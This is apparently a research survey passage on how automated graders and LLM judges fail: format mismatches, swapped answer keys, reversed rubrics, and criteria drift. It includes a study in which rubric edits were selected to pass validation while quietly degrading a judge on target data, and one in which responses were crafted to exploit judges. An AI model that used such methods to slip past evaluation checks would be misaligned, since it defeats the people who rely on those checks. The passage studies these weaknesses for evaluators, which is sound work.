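A rule-based grader can fail in more ways when a correct answer can take more forms. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a rule-based grader with general-verifier, a small model built for the paper, on questions from many subjects. General-verifier had done well on maths in Huang and colleagues' test. Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash had judged correct, general-verifier accepted 78.7% and a program based on Math-Verify accepted 22.2%.

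The comparison is biased towards general-verifier. Ma and colleagues had trained it to match Gemini's verdicts, and Gemini also supplied the labels here. The sample also contains only answers that Gemini accepted, so a grader that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The result shows that rules reject many answers a large model would accept, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers general-verifier accepts.

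The rejected answers show what goes wrong with each type:

| Type of answer | Answer key | Correct answer that a rule-based grader rejected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The option's letter | The option's text | Ma and colleagues |
| Number | A bare number | "115 students" | Pagadala and colleagues |
| Quantity with a unit | 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m | Ma and colleagues |
| Expression | One half in LaTeX | The same code with a full stop | *Where the Verifier Fails* |
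| List | 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | A sentence giving 30.0 torr and 26.32 torr | Ma and colleagues |

Ma and colleagues found that rules rejected correct answers most often when they were lists or text. The gap between the rules and general-verifier was wide in physics and engineering, where answers take many forms, and narrower in economics, where more questions are multiple choice. The choice of grader had a modest effect on training. After 120 training steps, a small model scored 60.1% with general-verifier and 58.1% with the rules on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On maths benchmarks, the scores were 50.4% and 50.0%, respectively.

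Model-based graders also have problems with format. In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, almost 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Human experts labelled each response. The researchers then gave model-based graders either the final answer alone, which QwQ-32B had written in a box, or the complete response, which averaged about 4,500 tokens.

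Grading the complete response instead of only the boxed answer improved some graders' results and worsened others'. XVerify-9B-C, a model trained to check answers, matched the experts' judgments on 89.1% of the boxed answers and 91.0% of the complete responses. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a smaller trained grader that reasons before giving a verdict, marked 94.0% of correct responses as correct when given only the boxed answer, but 86.4% when given the full text. Some of Li and colleagues' recall figures appear to be swapped between tables, so the accuracy figures are more reliable.

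A complete response gives the grader context that the boxed answer leaves out, but it can also contain several candidate answers. The experts marked a response wrong if it derived the right result and then gave a different final answer. A judge could easily accept such a response because the right result appears in the working.

Rule-based graders do best in maths, but maths was xVerify-9B-C's weakest subject. It agreed with the experts on 83.0% of complete responses in maths and 96.3% in chemistry. A general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, agreed on 91.3% in physics but only 54.6% in biology, where an organism or process can have technical, common and Latin names. Li and colleagues tested no rule-based graders on these questions, so their results cannot show which type of grader would have done better in each subject.

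The format of the grader's own verdict can also matter. When Li and colleagues limited graders to eight output tokens, general-verifier and the Qwen3 models returned no usable verdicts, because they write out their reasoning first. If an evaluation counts missing verdicts as incorrect, the target model could appear to get everything wrong.

### Short answers about images

These errors can add up in established benchmarks of questions about images. Many of these benchmarks ask for a word or short phrase and compare it with a list of accepted answers. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, DeepSeek-Chat, whether each of about 37,000 answers that six such benchmarks had marked wrong meant the same as the key. In one example, a model identified an airline as "Air France" and was marked wrong because the key was "Airfrance".

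For the four target models with openly released weights, the judge accepted between 28% and 48% of the errors on ST-VQA, a benchmark about text in photographs. On the machine-written questions of ChartQA, which mostly have numerical answers, it accepted at most 4% of the errors made by the four open models. Ye and colleagues also grouped those four models' errors by the type of answer:

| Type of answer | Share of scored errors that the judge accepted |
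|---|---|
| Numbers, dates, yes or no | 21.1% |
| Codes and identifiers | 21.4% |
| Text read from the image | 36.4% |
| Lists and combined answers | 39.2% |

As with the maths answers, a large share of rejections can be mistaken without changing the score much. On DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, the judge accepted 78% of the GPT-5.4 answers that had been marked wrong, which raised the model's score only from 95.5% to 99.0%.

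The judge was fairly reliable on this task, with 97.6% precision and 95.5% recall against human labels on 570 of the scored errors. However, it was not given the images, so it could only compare an answer with the key. Like the second stage of a hybrid grader, it reviewed only rejected answers, so it could only raise scores.

Better rules recovered some of the lost answers. Ye and colleagues wrote a program that accepts more forms of the reference answers and strips phrases such as "the answer is" from the responses. It raised scores by an average of 1.3 points and wrongly rejected only four answers that had previously passed. But it recovered only about 17% of the lost answers that the judge had accepted. Most of the rest involved paraphrases or alternative names, which are hard to capture in fixed rules.

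Corrections also depend on which model acts as judge. DeepSeek-Chat accepted 31.5% of the answers that had been scored as errors, and a second model accepted 33.7%. The two agreed almost exactly on which benchmarks had the most wrongly rejected answers, but they gave different verdicts on 10.5% of individual answers. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than any single correction.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MInfoVisQA*, a benchmark of questions about charts and tables in 24 languages, measured the effect on final scores. Their hybrid grader combines direct matching with a judge, and they ran three judges on the same answers:

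| Target model | Direct matches alone | GPT-6-Astra as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | Qwen3.8-27B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 43.8% | 81.9% | 83.2% | 81.9% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 48.6% | 79.9% | 81.0% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 38.1% | 78.3% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.1% | 74.0% | 74.9% | 71.6% |

Replacing GPT-6-Astra with another judge changed scores by up to 2.4 points but left the four models in the same order. Using direct matching alone, without a judge, would have had a much larger effect, putting Gemini-3.8-Flash almost five points ahead of GPT-6-Astra, whereas all three judges put it at least two points behind. GPT-6-Astra judged its own answers, but the other two judges also ranked it first, so self-preference cannot explain the result. Jiang and colleagues had no human labels for these verdicts, so they could not say which judge was most accurate.

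### When format changes a comparison

Large format errors can leave a ranking intact if they affect every model about equally. On ST-VQA, the judge's corrections raised the four open models' scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points, but their order did not change. One neighbouring pair swapped places on each of TextVQA and DocVQA. The gaps between models were less stable. Gemma 3's lead over Llama 3.2 on ST-VQA grew from 1.4 points to 3.7.

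Several other rescorings made little difference. In RedSage-Bench, where the choice of metric moved Primus-Merged by 79.7 points, the median change among the eight affected models was 1.3 points. Pagadala and colleagues also checked their main experiment, in which four models received passages containing the right answer after a confident wrong one. The models repeated the wrong answer in 9.1% of responses, whether scored by a judge or by simple string matching. The two methods disagreed on only ten responses, five in each direction.

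The same paper therefore contains one result that was an artifact of the grader and another that hardly depended on the grader. Both experiments used short answers, but in the first, the extra text appeared more often in one condition than in the other, so the errors did not cancel out. Whether a comparison is safe depends less on the average size of a grader's format errors than on whether one model or condition has a habit that the others lack, such as adding citations, repeating the question or writing units.

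Berriche and colleagues report much larger changes in rankings. After they standardised the eight benchmarks, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. But they also changed prompts and generation settings and collected new responses, so these shifts reflect changes to the whole evaluation procedure, not just the grader.

Format is least likely to matter when the answer is a single number or letter, all models follow the requested format, and the differences between them are large. If evaluators have kept the original responses, they can check format compliance without new labels by rescoring the responses with another extraction rule. They can then look at the change for each model and condition separately, since an average would have hidden Primus-Merged's 79.7-point change. Two rules can agree and still be wrong if both misread the same responses. Pagadala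 and colleagues found the citation problem only by reading responses that their program had marked wrong.

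## Judges given a different answer key

In the maths and format tests, the answer key stayed the same and graders had to recognise answers that matched it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) changed the key. They had thirteen judges grade responses that clearly matched or contradicted the original key, then grade the same responses against a key with a different answer. A judge that only compares the response with the key should do equally well both times. Most did much worse with the new key, often because they rejected responses that matched it.

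### Four pairings for each question

Lee and colleagues drew 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google), PopQA (facts about more and less famous subjects) and SciQ (school-level science). They took another 452 from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. The basic version of the experiment replaced the original key with a random answer of the same type from the same collection, such as one person's name with another's. GPT-4o wrote one response to fit each key, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

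One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original key is Shere Khan, and the new one is Bing Russell, an American actor. Two keys and two responses make four pairings:

| Answer key | Response names | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

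The last two verdicts contradict the book, but the judge's task is to compare the response with the key. The instructions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark whose grading prompt many evaluators reuse. When GPT-4o had to reason before grading the third pairing, it wrote that the key was incorrect, named Shere Khan as the right answer and marked the response wrong.

A judge's accuracy with a key is its share of right verdicts over the two pairings that use that key. The paper's main measure is the difference:

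accuracy gap = accuracy with the original key − accuracy with the new key

A judge that always follows the key has a gap of zero. One that ignored the key and graded from its own knowledge would get both new-key pairings wrong, so its accuracy would fall to 0%. An accuracy of 50% is harder to interpret because a judge can reach it by either rejecting or accepting both responses.

### Thirteen judges on science questions

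For most judges, the gap was largest on SciQ. The table shows the SciQ results with random new keys. The last two columns split the new-key accuracy into its two pairings.

| Judge | Accuracy, original key | Accuracy, new key | Responses matching the new key that it accepted | Responses giving the old answer that it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
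| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 25.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 18.2% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
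| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 32.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o rejected 86% of the responses that matched the new key. It also rejected most responses that gave the old answer, so it was not simply grading from its own knowledge. Its verdicts are more consistent with requiring a response to match both the key and GPT-4o's own knowledge, which no response could do here.

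Nine of the thirteen judges erred mainly by rejecting responses that matched the new key, and such rejections make up about 65% of all the new-key errors in the table. The other four, GPT-5, Qwen-2.5-72B and the two reasoning versions of Qwen-3, more often erred by accepting the old answer. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B has almost the same new-key accuracy as Qwen-2.5-7B but makes nearly opposite errors. It accepted most responses whether they gave the new answer or the old one, as if agreement with either the key or its own knowledge were enough.

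These judges' high accuracy with the original keys shows that they can compare a response with a reference. Zhang (2026) similarly found in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* that four judges, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, accepted 94% to 100% of responses that copied an unaltered reference word for word. In the swapped-key experiment, however, GPT-4.1 accepted only 32% of responses that matched a random SciQ key.

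### Absurd keys and plausible ones

A real correction to an answer key rarely changes the answer as drastically as from a tiger to an actor. Lee and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5 write plausible wrong answers, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of, and kept only those that none of the thirteen judges endorsed as correct. They also tested less plausible keys that changed the type of answer, so that a question about a goalkeeper might have the key "Paris".

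GPT-4o's gap on NQ-Open was 13 points with plausible keys, 37 with random ones and 49 when the type changed. GPT-5's gaps were about 1, 3 and 12 points, respectively. The results for plausible keys are probably the best guide to ordinary corrections, and they are much better than the headline figures.

Grading errors can still distort a comparison between models. On SciQ with plausible keys, GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of responses that matched the new key and 6.3% of those that gave the old answer. Suppose maintainers correct the keys for a group of questions. One target model gives the new answer to 80% of the questions, another gives it to 30%, and both give the old answer to the rest. With these error rates, GPT-4o would score the models at about 50% and 23%, shrinking the gap from 50 points to 27. GPT-5 would score them at about 81% and 32%.

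### Evidence that judges fall back on their own knowledge

If a judge's own knowledge causes the failures, the judge should fail less often when the new key agrees with that knowledge. To test this, Lee and colleagues took the questions that a judge had answered differently from the original key and made the judge's answer the new key. On NQ-Open, the gap nearly disappeared, so the judges can follow a replaced key when it does not contradict their own answer.

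The test also suggests a limit to this explanation, since disagreement alone is apparently not enough to make a judge override the key. On these questions the original key contradicted the judge's answer, yet the judge was about as accurate with that key as with its own answer. The judges may have been unsure of these answers, since they had got the questions wrong.

Two other tests fit this reading. For questions about people, the researchers used either the 50 people in PopQA with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages or the 50 with the least-viewed. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. A model has learned enough about Dwayne Johnson to rule him out as the star of *The Elephant Man*, but it may have learned nothing that rules out an obscure person. On FreshQA, the gap was small for facts that change quickly and larger for stable ones, which models are likely to be more certain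 about.

The researchers also read GPT-4o's reasoning in 50 cases where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all 50, the model used outside knowledge to overrule the answer key. The researchers selected only this kind of error, so the result does not show how often the model does this when it makes other errors.

The experiment covers only factual questions, but prior beliefs also affect other kinds of grading. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that judges' beliefs distorted their ratings of how persuasive a text was. Belief-dependent inflation of ratings accounted for 88% of the failures they analysed. They found the same limitation in essay grading and debate judging.

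### What prompting changes

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o to test whether the problem could be fixed by telling the judge to follow the key or by three other changes to the prompt. The figures are accuracy gaps in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Prompt | SciQ, random keys | SciQ, plausible keys | PopQA, random keys | PopQA, plausible keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
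| Instruction to use only the key | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Worked examples with swapped keys | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Majority vote over several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The explicit instruction said that the key might differ from GPT-4o's own knowledge and that GPT-4o should not override it. The instruction reduced the gap on all four question sets, but by at most two points when the keys were plausible. Evaluators use similar wording in practice. For example, the judge prompt in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) forbids the use of external knowledge.

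Reasoning before the verdict helped with plausible keys on every question set. With random keys, it increased the gap on three of the four sets, most on SciQ, and reduced it on PopQA. This may be because reasoning gives the model more opportunity to recognize both that a response matches the key and that the key is absurd. The wording of the whole prompt also matters. With another published grading prompt, GPT-4o's gap on SciQ with random keys was 74.3 points.

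### Whether more capable judges do better

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as judges become more capable. Their figures support this for larger judges, but not for more capable judges in general. The table compares related judges, again by the accuracy gap, in points, when they are given random keys.

| Change of judge | Gap on SciQ | Gap on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, from 8B to 70B | 48.0 to 41.1 | 30.8 to 27.6 |
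| Qwen-2.5, from 7B to 72B | 42.3 to 57.6 | 23.7 to 24.2 |
| Qwen-3, from 4B to 30B | 44.3 to 49.3 | 23.7 to 28.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, from standard to reasoning | 44.3 to 40.0 | 23.7 to 14.6 |
| Qwen-3-30B, from standard to reasoning | 49.3 to 13.8 | 28.9 to 7.2 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 48.7 to 2.3 | 37.3 to 2.8 |

Among the standard models, more parameters helped in one family and hurt in two. The reasoning versions all did better than their standard counterparts, and among these the larger model had a much smaller gap. GPT-5 had almost no gap except when the type of answer changed. The paper's claim that every judge's accuracy drops substantially is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's loss of 0.4 to 2.8 points with random keys.

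GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways, so this comparison cannot show that reasoning made the difference. The Qwen comparison is better controlled and suggests that training a model to reason helps. Asking a standard model to reason is not a reliable substitute, since it made GPT-4o worse on SciQ. In late 2026, the large failures in this experiment are therefore mainly a warning about older and smaller judges, which are still common because they are cheap.

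Other studies describe the opposite risk, that a judge defers too much to the reference it is given. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) modified responses to exploit judges' reliance on reference answers and scoring rubrics. They found that judges can fixate on a reference and penalise valid solutions that differ from it, and that reasoning models were more susceptible. In some tests of this fixation, the attack misled the reasoning model QwQ-32B more than 45% of the time. The deference that helps a reasoning model follow a swapped key may also lead it to penalise good answers when a question has several.

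Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, also found that the effect of a reference answer depends on the task. It helped judges on questions with a single answer. In news summarisation, where many summaries are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision that judges had gained from seeing the article.

Judges can also defer to false information. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect a database and confirmed that all 200 rows had been copied correctly. The judge still marked the run as a failure after receiving a false assessment labelled as an expert's.

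### When a judge should depart from the key

A judge that overrules the answer key scores more accurately when the key is wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the keys of five factual benchmarks with current information from the web. Between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions had outdated keys by July 2025. One benchmark, SelfAware, still listed China as the most populous country, so a judge that followed the key would mark "India" wrong. GPT-4o-mini gave an up-to-date answer that contradicted the key on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark. These figures are approximate because the search system used to find current answers was right only about 90% of the time. Faulty keys also occur outside factual benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

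Some evaluators want the judge to use its own knowledge. In *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026), three judges graded mainly from their knowledge of telecommunications and used the reference only as a guide. Judges occasionally do this without being asked. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one in which the judge ignored the key. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the key named an actor from the film. The response explained that the two characters have no names, a reasonable answer to a vague question.

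The value of this discretion depends on the judge's knowledge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question and use their own answer as the reference. This made them better at spotting wrong responses when they could answer correctly, but led them to penalise correct responses when they could not. If SelfAware's maintainers changed the key to "India", a judge with outdated information might override the key and reject the right answer, just as a judge with current information would have overridden the old key to accept it. Two judges could also apply different criteria to the same question without the evaluator knowing.

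When the answer key is deliberately counterfactual, a judge that departs from it is always wrong. *Cortex* (2026) changes facts stored in a model and tests whether the model then gives the new answer. A judge that rejected the new answer because it is false would report that a successful edit had failed. In a related experiment, *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) instead has its judge sort each response by whether it gives the answer the model remembers, the conflicting answer in the supplied material, or neither. The judge does not have to call a false statement correct, which probably reduces the conflict with what it learned in training.

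An evaluator can score by the key and still learn about its errors by asking the judge for both a verdict based on the key and a separate warning if the key looks wrong. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tried something similar when judges checked documents against a damaged record. It added a reply code for conflicts between the record and the evidence, and counted those replies separately. But a missing warning would not prove that the key is right. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that judges underuse verdicts that do not take a side, even when their instructions allow them. The judges often listed the evidence against their verdict before giving it.

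After correcting an answer key, evaluators can also test the judge on the questions that changed. They can submit the new answer as a response, which the judge should accept, and then the old answer, which it should reject if the two conflict. As in the audit of rewritten maths answers, evaluators know the right verdicts from the test's design, so nobody has to label the responses.

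## Judges given a reversed or edited rubric

A rubric describes what a response should contain, so the judge has to decide whether the description fits instead of matching the response to an answer key. To test whether a judge uses that description, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. A response that meets a criterion should fail the opposite criterion, so a judge that follows the rubric should change its verdict. As with the swapped answer keys, the researchers could count errors without having people grade the responses.

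### Reversing a criterion

The test used HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Bagaria and colleagues sampled 1,000 conversations, with responses from two models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Another model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the pairs of original and reversed criteria by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, graded each response against both versions. Its verdict changed on 16.8% of Gemma's responses and 32.2% of Llama's.

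| Judge's verdicts on the two versions | Gemma's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Met one version, failed the other | 168 | 322 |
| Failed both | 824 | 646 |
| Met both | 8 | 31 |

In most of the apparent errors, the judge failed a response on both versions of the criterion. Whether these are real errors depends on how Mistral-7B reversed the criterion. If "advises the patient to see a doctor" became "does not advise the patient to see a doctor", every response meets exactly one version. If it became "advises the patient not to see a doctor", a response that never mentions doctors meets neither, and the judge is right to fail it on both. The hand check confirmed that the meaning was reversed, but a pair of the second kind could pass such a check, so the true error rates could be lower than the reported 83% and 68%.

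The changed verdicts are not good evidence that the judge understood the reversal, either. It accepted 13.3% of Gemma's responses under one version of the rubric and 5.1% under the other. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those acceptance rates would differ on about 17.0% of responses, almost exactly the observed figure. The same calculation for Llama gives 32.7%, and the observed figure was 32.2%. The judge's verdict under one version was therefore almost no help in predicting its verdict under the other.

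In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion the same and reversed the response. Mistral-7B wrote one response to satisfy each criterion and another to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge graded both responses correctly in 37.7% of pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and graded both incorrectly in 17.8%. These counts give a recall of 59% and a specificity of 60%, compared with 50% on each for random guessing.

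This judge was therefore unreliable even with ordinary criteria, and the experiments do not show that reversed rubrics cause a special problem. In the swapped-key experiment, by contrast, the judges were accurate before the key changed, so the later drop had a clear cause. Mistral-7B may also have caused some of the errors here by writing responses that did not satisfy or violate the criterion as instructed. The paper's claim that its findings do not reflect a limit of model capacity is unproven, because the only judge tested was a small model from 2024.

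### Predicting a verdict without the response

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier based on PubMedBERT, a small biomedical language model, to predict the judge's verdicts from the criterion text alone, without the conversation or the response. They trained it on 80% of about 43,000 criteria and tested it on the rest, separately for each target model.

The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on "met" and on "not met" verdicts, ranged from 80% for Gemma to 88% for MedLLaMA, a medical model. Guessing would give 50%. Plain accuracy is less informative because one verdict was much more common than the other. For Gemma, plain accuracy was 83%, but always predicting the more common verdict would have given 89%.

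The paper takes this result as a sign that the wording of a rubric influences the judge independently of the response, but the result could also arise because some criteria are harder to meet. A teacher who knows which exam question is hardest can predict, without reading any answers, that most students will get it wrong. The criteria that the judge marked "not met" tended to be longer and to use words such as "fail" and "not" more often. A longer criterion often contains more conditions, and a criterion that describes a fault should be marked "not met" whenever the response avoids the fault.

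The classifier might therefore predict a perfect judge's verdicts about as well. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty could explain the association, which is why they ran the reversal experiments. A sharper test would be to train the classifier to predict the judge's mistakes, identified by comparison with human verdicts on the same responses. If the classifier could predict these mistakes from the criterion's text, the wording would probably be misleading the judge.

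### How newer judges respond to a changed rule

Newer judges do respond to changes in a rule. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked five judges whether AI agents had acted safely, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Both policies covered the same risks, but the strict one might prohibit "any violation" where the lenient one prohibited only "clear and significant violations". Each judge graded 200 records of agents' actions.

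The relaxed policy changed 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts, 35% of Gemini 3 Flash's, 59% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, 62% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 71% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Of these 516 changes, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Rewrites that preserved the policy's meaning had a much smaller effect. The largest increase in changed verdicts over rerunning the same prompt was 10.4 percentage points, for Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.6-Sol showed no increase. Weng and colleagues conclude that judges react about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones, but their figures show a large difference.

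The judges agreed on the direction of the change far more than on its size. Judges could also produce this pattern by becoming more lenient about everything, without working out which actions the new policy permits. Reversing a criterion is a harder test because judges have to accept what they used to reject and reject what they used to accept.

Negation causes errors even when nobody has changed the rule. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested judges on customer-support conversations in Korean, with each requirement worded both positively and negatively. Negative wording lowered agreement, and the drop was much larger in Korean than in English. In one case, the judge correctly identified what happened in the conversation but then applied the negative rule backwards. An evaluator who read only the judge's explanation would have missed the error. The paper recommends positive wording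 where possible.

Judges can make a similar mistake with rubrics that deduct points for faults. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains at length in its judge prompt that "met" means the response has the fault and should lose points. Without that explanation, a judge might mark the criterion "not met" because the response is bad, and the response would keep points it should lose.

Leading models also sometimes apply a different criterion from the written one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from judges checking AI agents' work. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer describing a software filter because the answer did not call the filter a necessary safeguard, though the rubric did not require this. GPT-5.4 accepted a set of software tests after seeing that some met the requirement, although others violated it. In another case, a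 judge ignored a rule about which language to use and rewarded the response for matching the language of the user's request. This resembles the swapped-key failures, except that the judge replaced the written criterion with a general norm rather than with factual knowledge. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often such errors occur.

### Why people revise their criteria

Evaluators often edit rubrics because grading changes their view of what a good response is. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift". They watched nine industry practitioners build automated graders with a tool called EvalGen. The researchers gave the practitioners outputs from a language model that had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The practitioners marked outputs as good or bad, and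 for each criterion EvalGen chose the program or judge prompt that best matched their marks.

Five of the nine participants revised their criteria as they graded. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those in which most entities were proper nouns. One of the two gave some outputs a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

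Changing a criterion partway through grading causes a problem for anyone who uses the grades to validate a judge. Suppose a person grades 100 outputs but changes the criterion after the first 40, and 10 of those 40 would get a different grade under the new criterion. A judge that applies the new criterion perfectly will agree with only 90% of the grades. The other 10% will look like the judge's errors unless the person regrades the first 40 outputs.

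People can also mean different criteria by the same words. All the participants had a rule against hashtags in the output. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same program, which only checked for the hashtag character, so the program's results matched the second participant's grades but not the first's.

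Shankar and colleagues concluded that people cannot fully define their criteria before they look at outputs. The study had only nine participants, working mostly on one task, so it cannot show how common it is for criteria to drift, but it gives a good reason not to treat a rubric's first version as final. One participant recommended that everyone review at least 20 examples before choosing criteria.

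### Edits that pass validation

After editing a rubric, evaluators usually check that the judge still agrees with human labels on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, showed that a rubric can pass this check and still make the judge much worse on other data. They call this rubric-induced preference drift. If A is the judge's agreement with human labels, R the original rubric and R′ the edited one, drift occurs when both of these hold:

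A(R′, benchmark) ≥ A(R, benchmark) − ε

A(R′, target) < A(R, target) − τ

Here the target is the data evaluators will use the rubric on, ε is a small tolerance, and τ is the size of loss that counts as drift.

The judges chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Ding and colleagues built four pairs of benchmark and target data from five collections of human preferences: UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena, RMB, Anthropic's hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rubrics, and Qwen3-14B was the judge during editing. In the main experiment, the researchers deliberately selected rubrics that kept accuracy on the benchmark but lowered it on the target. For comparison, they also had rubrics rewritten without feedback on performance. The table shows Qwen3-14B's accuracy on data not used for editing.

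| Data pair | Benchmark, original → selected rubric | Target, original → selected rubric | Target, rubric edited without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real (helpfulness) | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% | 57.2% |
| Ultra-Creative (helpfulness) | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% | 56.2% |
| SafeRLHF-RMB (harmlessness) | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% | 80.2% |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% | 67.7% |

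The largest loss was 27.9 points on SafeRLHF-RMB, which left the judge's accuracy close to chance even though its benchmark accuracy had risen. The same rubric lowered Gemma-3-27B's target accuracy from 82.2% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-V3's from 73.1% to 54.3%. The judges were evidently using the rubric, since the same edit lowered target accuracy for all three.

Someone reading the new rubrics might not have noticed the problem. In 30 comparisons of each selected rubric with the original, a separate language model chose the new one every time. The edits mostly changed the relative importance of reasonable considerations. For example, one harmlessness rubric put more weight on avoiding advice that someone could act on. Using it, the judge chose a noncommittal answer over one that recommended reporting a theft when a user asked whether to report one they had seen.

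Some changed verdicts are defensible. In one helpfulness example, the user had asked for a short answer to a technical question, and the edited rubric led the judge to prefer the shorter response. The human labels stayed fixed, so every verdict that differs from them counts as an error in the accuracy figures, even when the new rubric is reasonable.

The 27.9-point loss shows how much damage someone can do on purpose with access to examples of the target data. The rubrics edited without feedback are better evidence of accidental damage. They lowered target accuracy in nine of the twelve combinations of four data pairs and three judges. The average change across all twelve was a loss of 1.3 points, with a range from a loss of 5.0 to a gain of 3.7. Ding and colleagues also tried two standard methods of improving prompts, which caused larger losses in many cases. But they gave those methods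 the same goal of reversing correct verdicts on the target, so the results do not show what happens when evaluators use the methods to improve a rubric.

Developers also use judges' preferences to train models, and Ding and colleagues found that the judge's errors carried over to the trained models. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on Qwen3-14B's choices under the original rubric and another on its choices under the selected rubric. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the two models' responses. When both models were trained and tested on the target data, the one trained with the selected rubric won 40.2% of comparisons on Ultra-Real and 41.7% on Anthropic-SafeRLHF, where 50% would mean no difference.

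After training on both kinds of data from Anthropic-SafeRLHF, the model won only 23.9% of comparisons on the benchmark. This was its worst result, even though the judge had passed validation on benchmark data. Ding and colleagues explain that validation covers a fixed set of responses, while training leads the model to write new ones that nobody has checked. In their examples, this model refused a harmless question about what people find attractive and answered a yes-or-no question with a single word.

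### Comparing verdicts under three rubrics

Validation failed in that experiment because the human labels covered only the benchmark. Evaluators can look for unstable verdicts on the target data without labels by running several versions of a rubric and comparing the results. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, used three versions with five judges, who again chose between two responses:

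| Rubric | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| Standard | Choose the better or correct response |
| Strict | A response with any material error of fact or instruction-following should lose |
| Evidence-first | Check factual support and compliance with the instructions internally, then choose |

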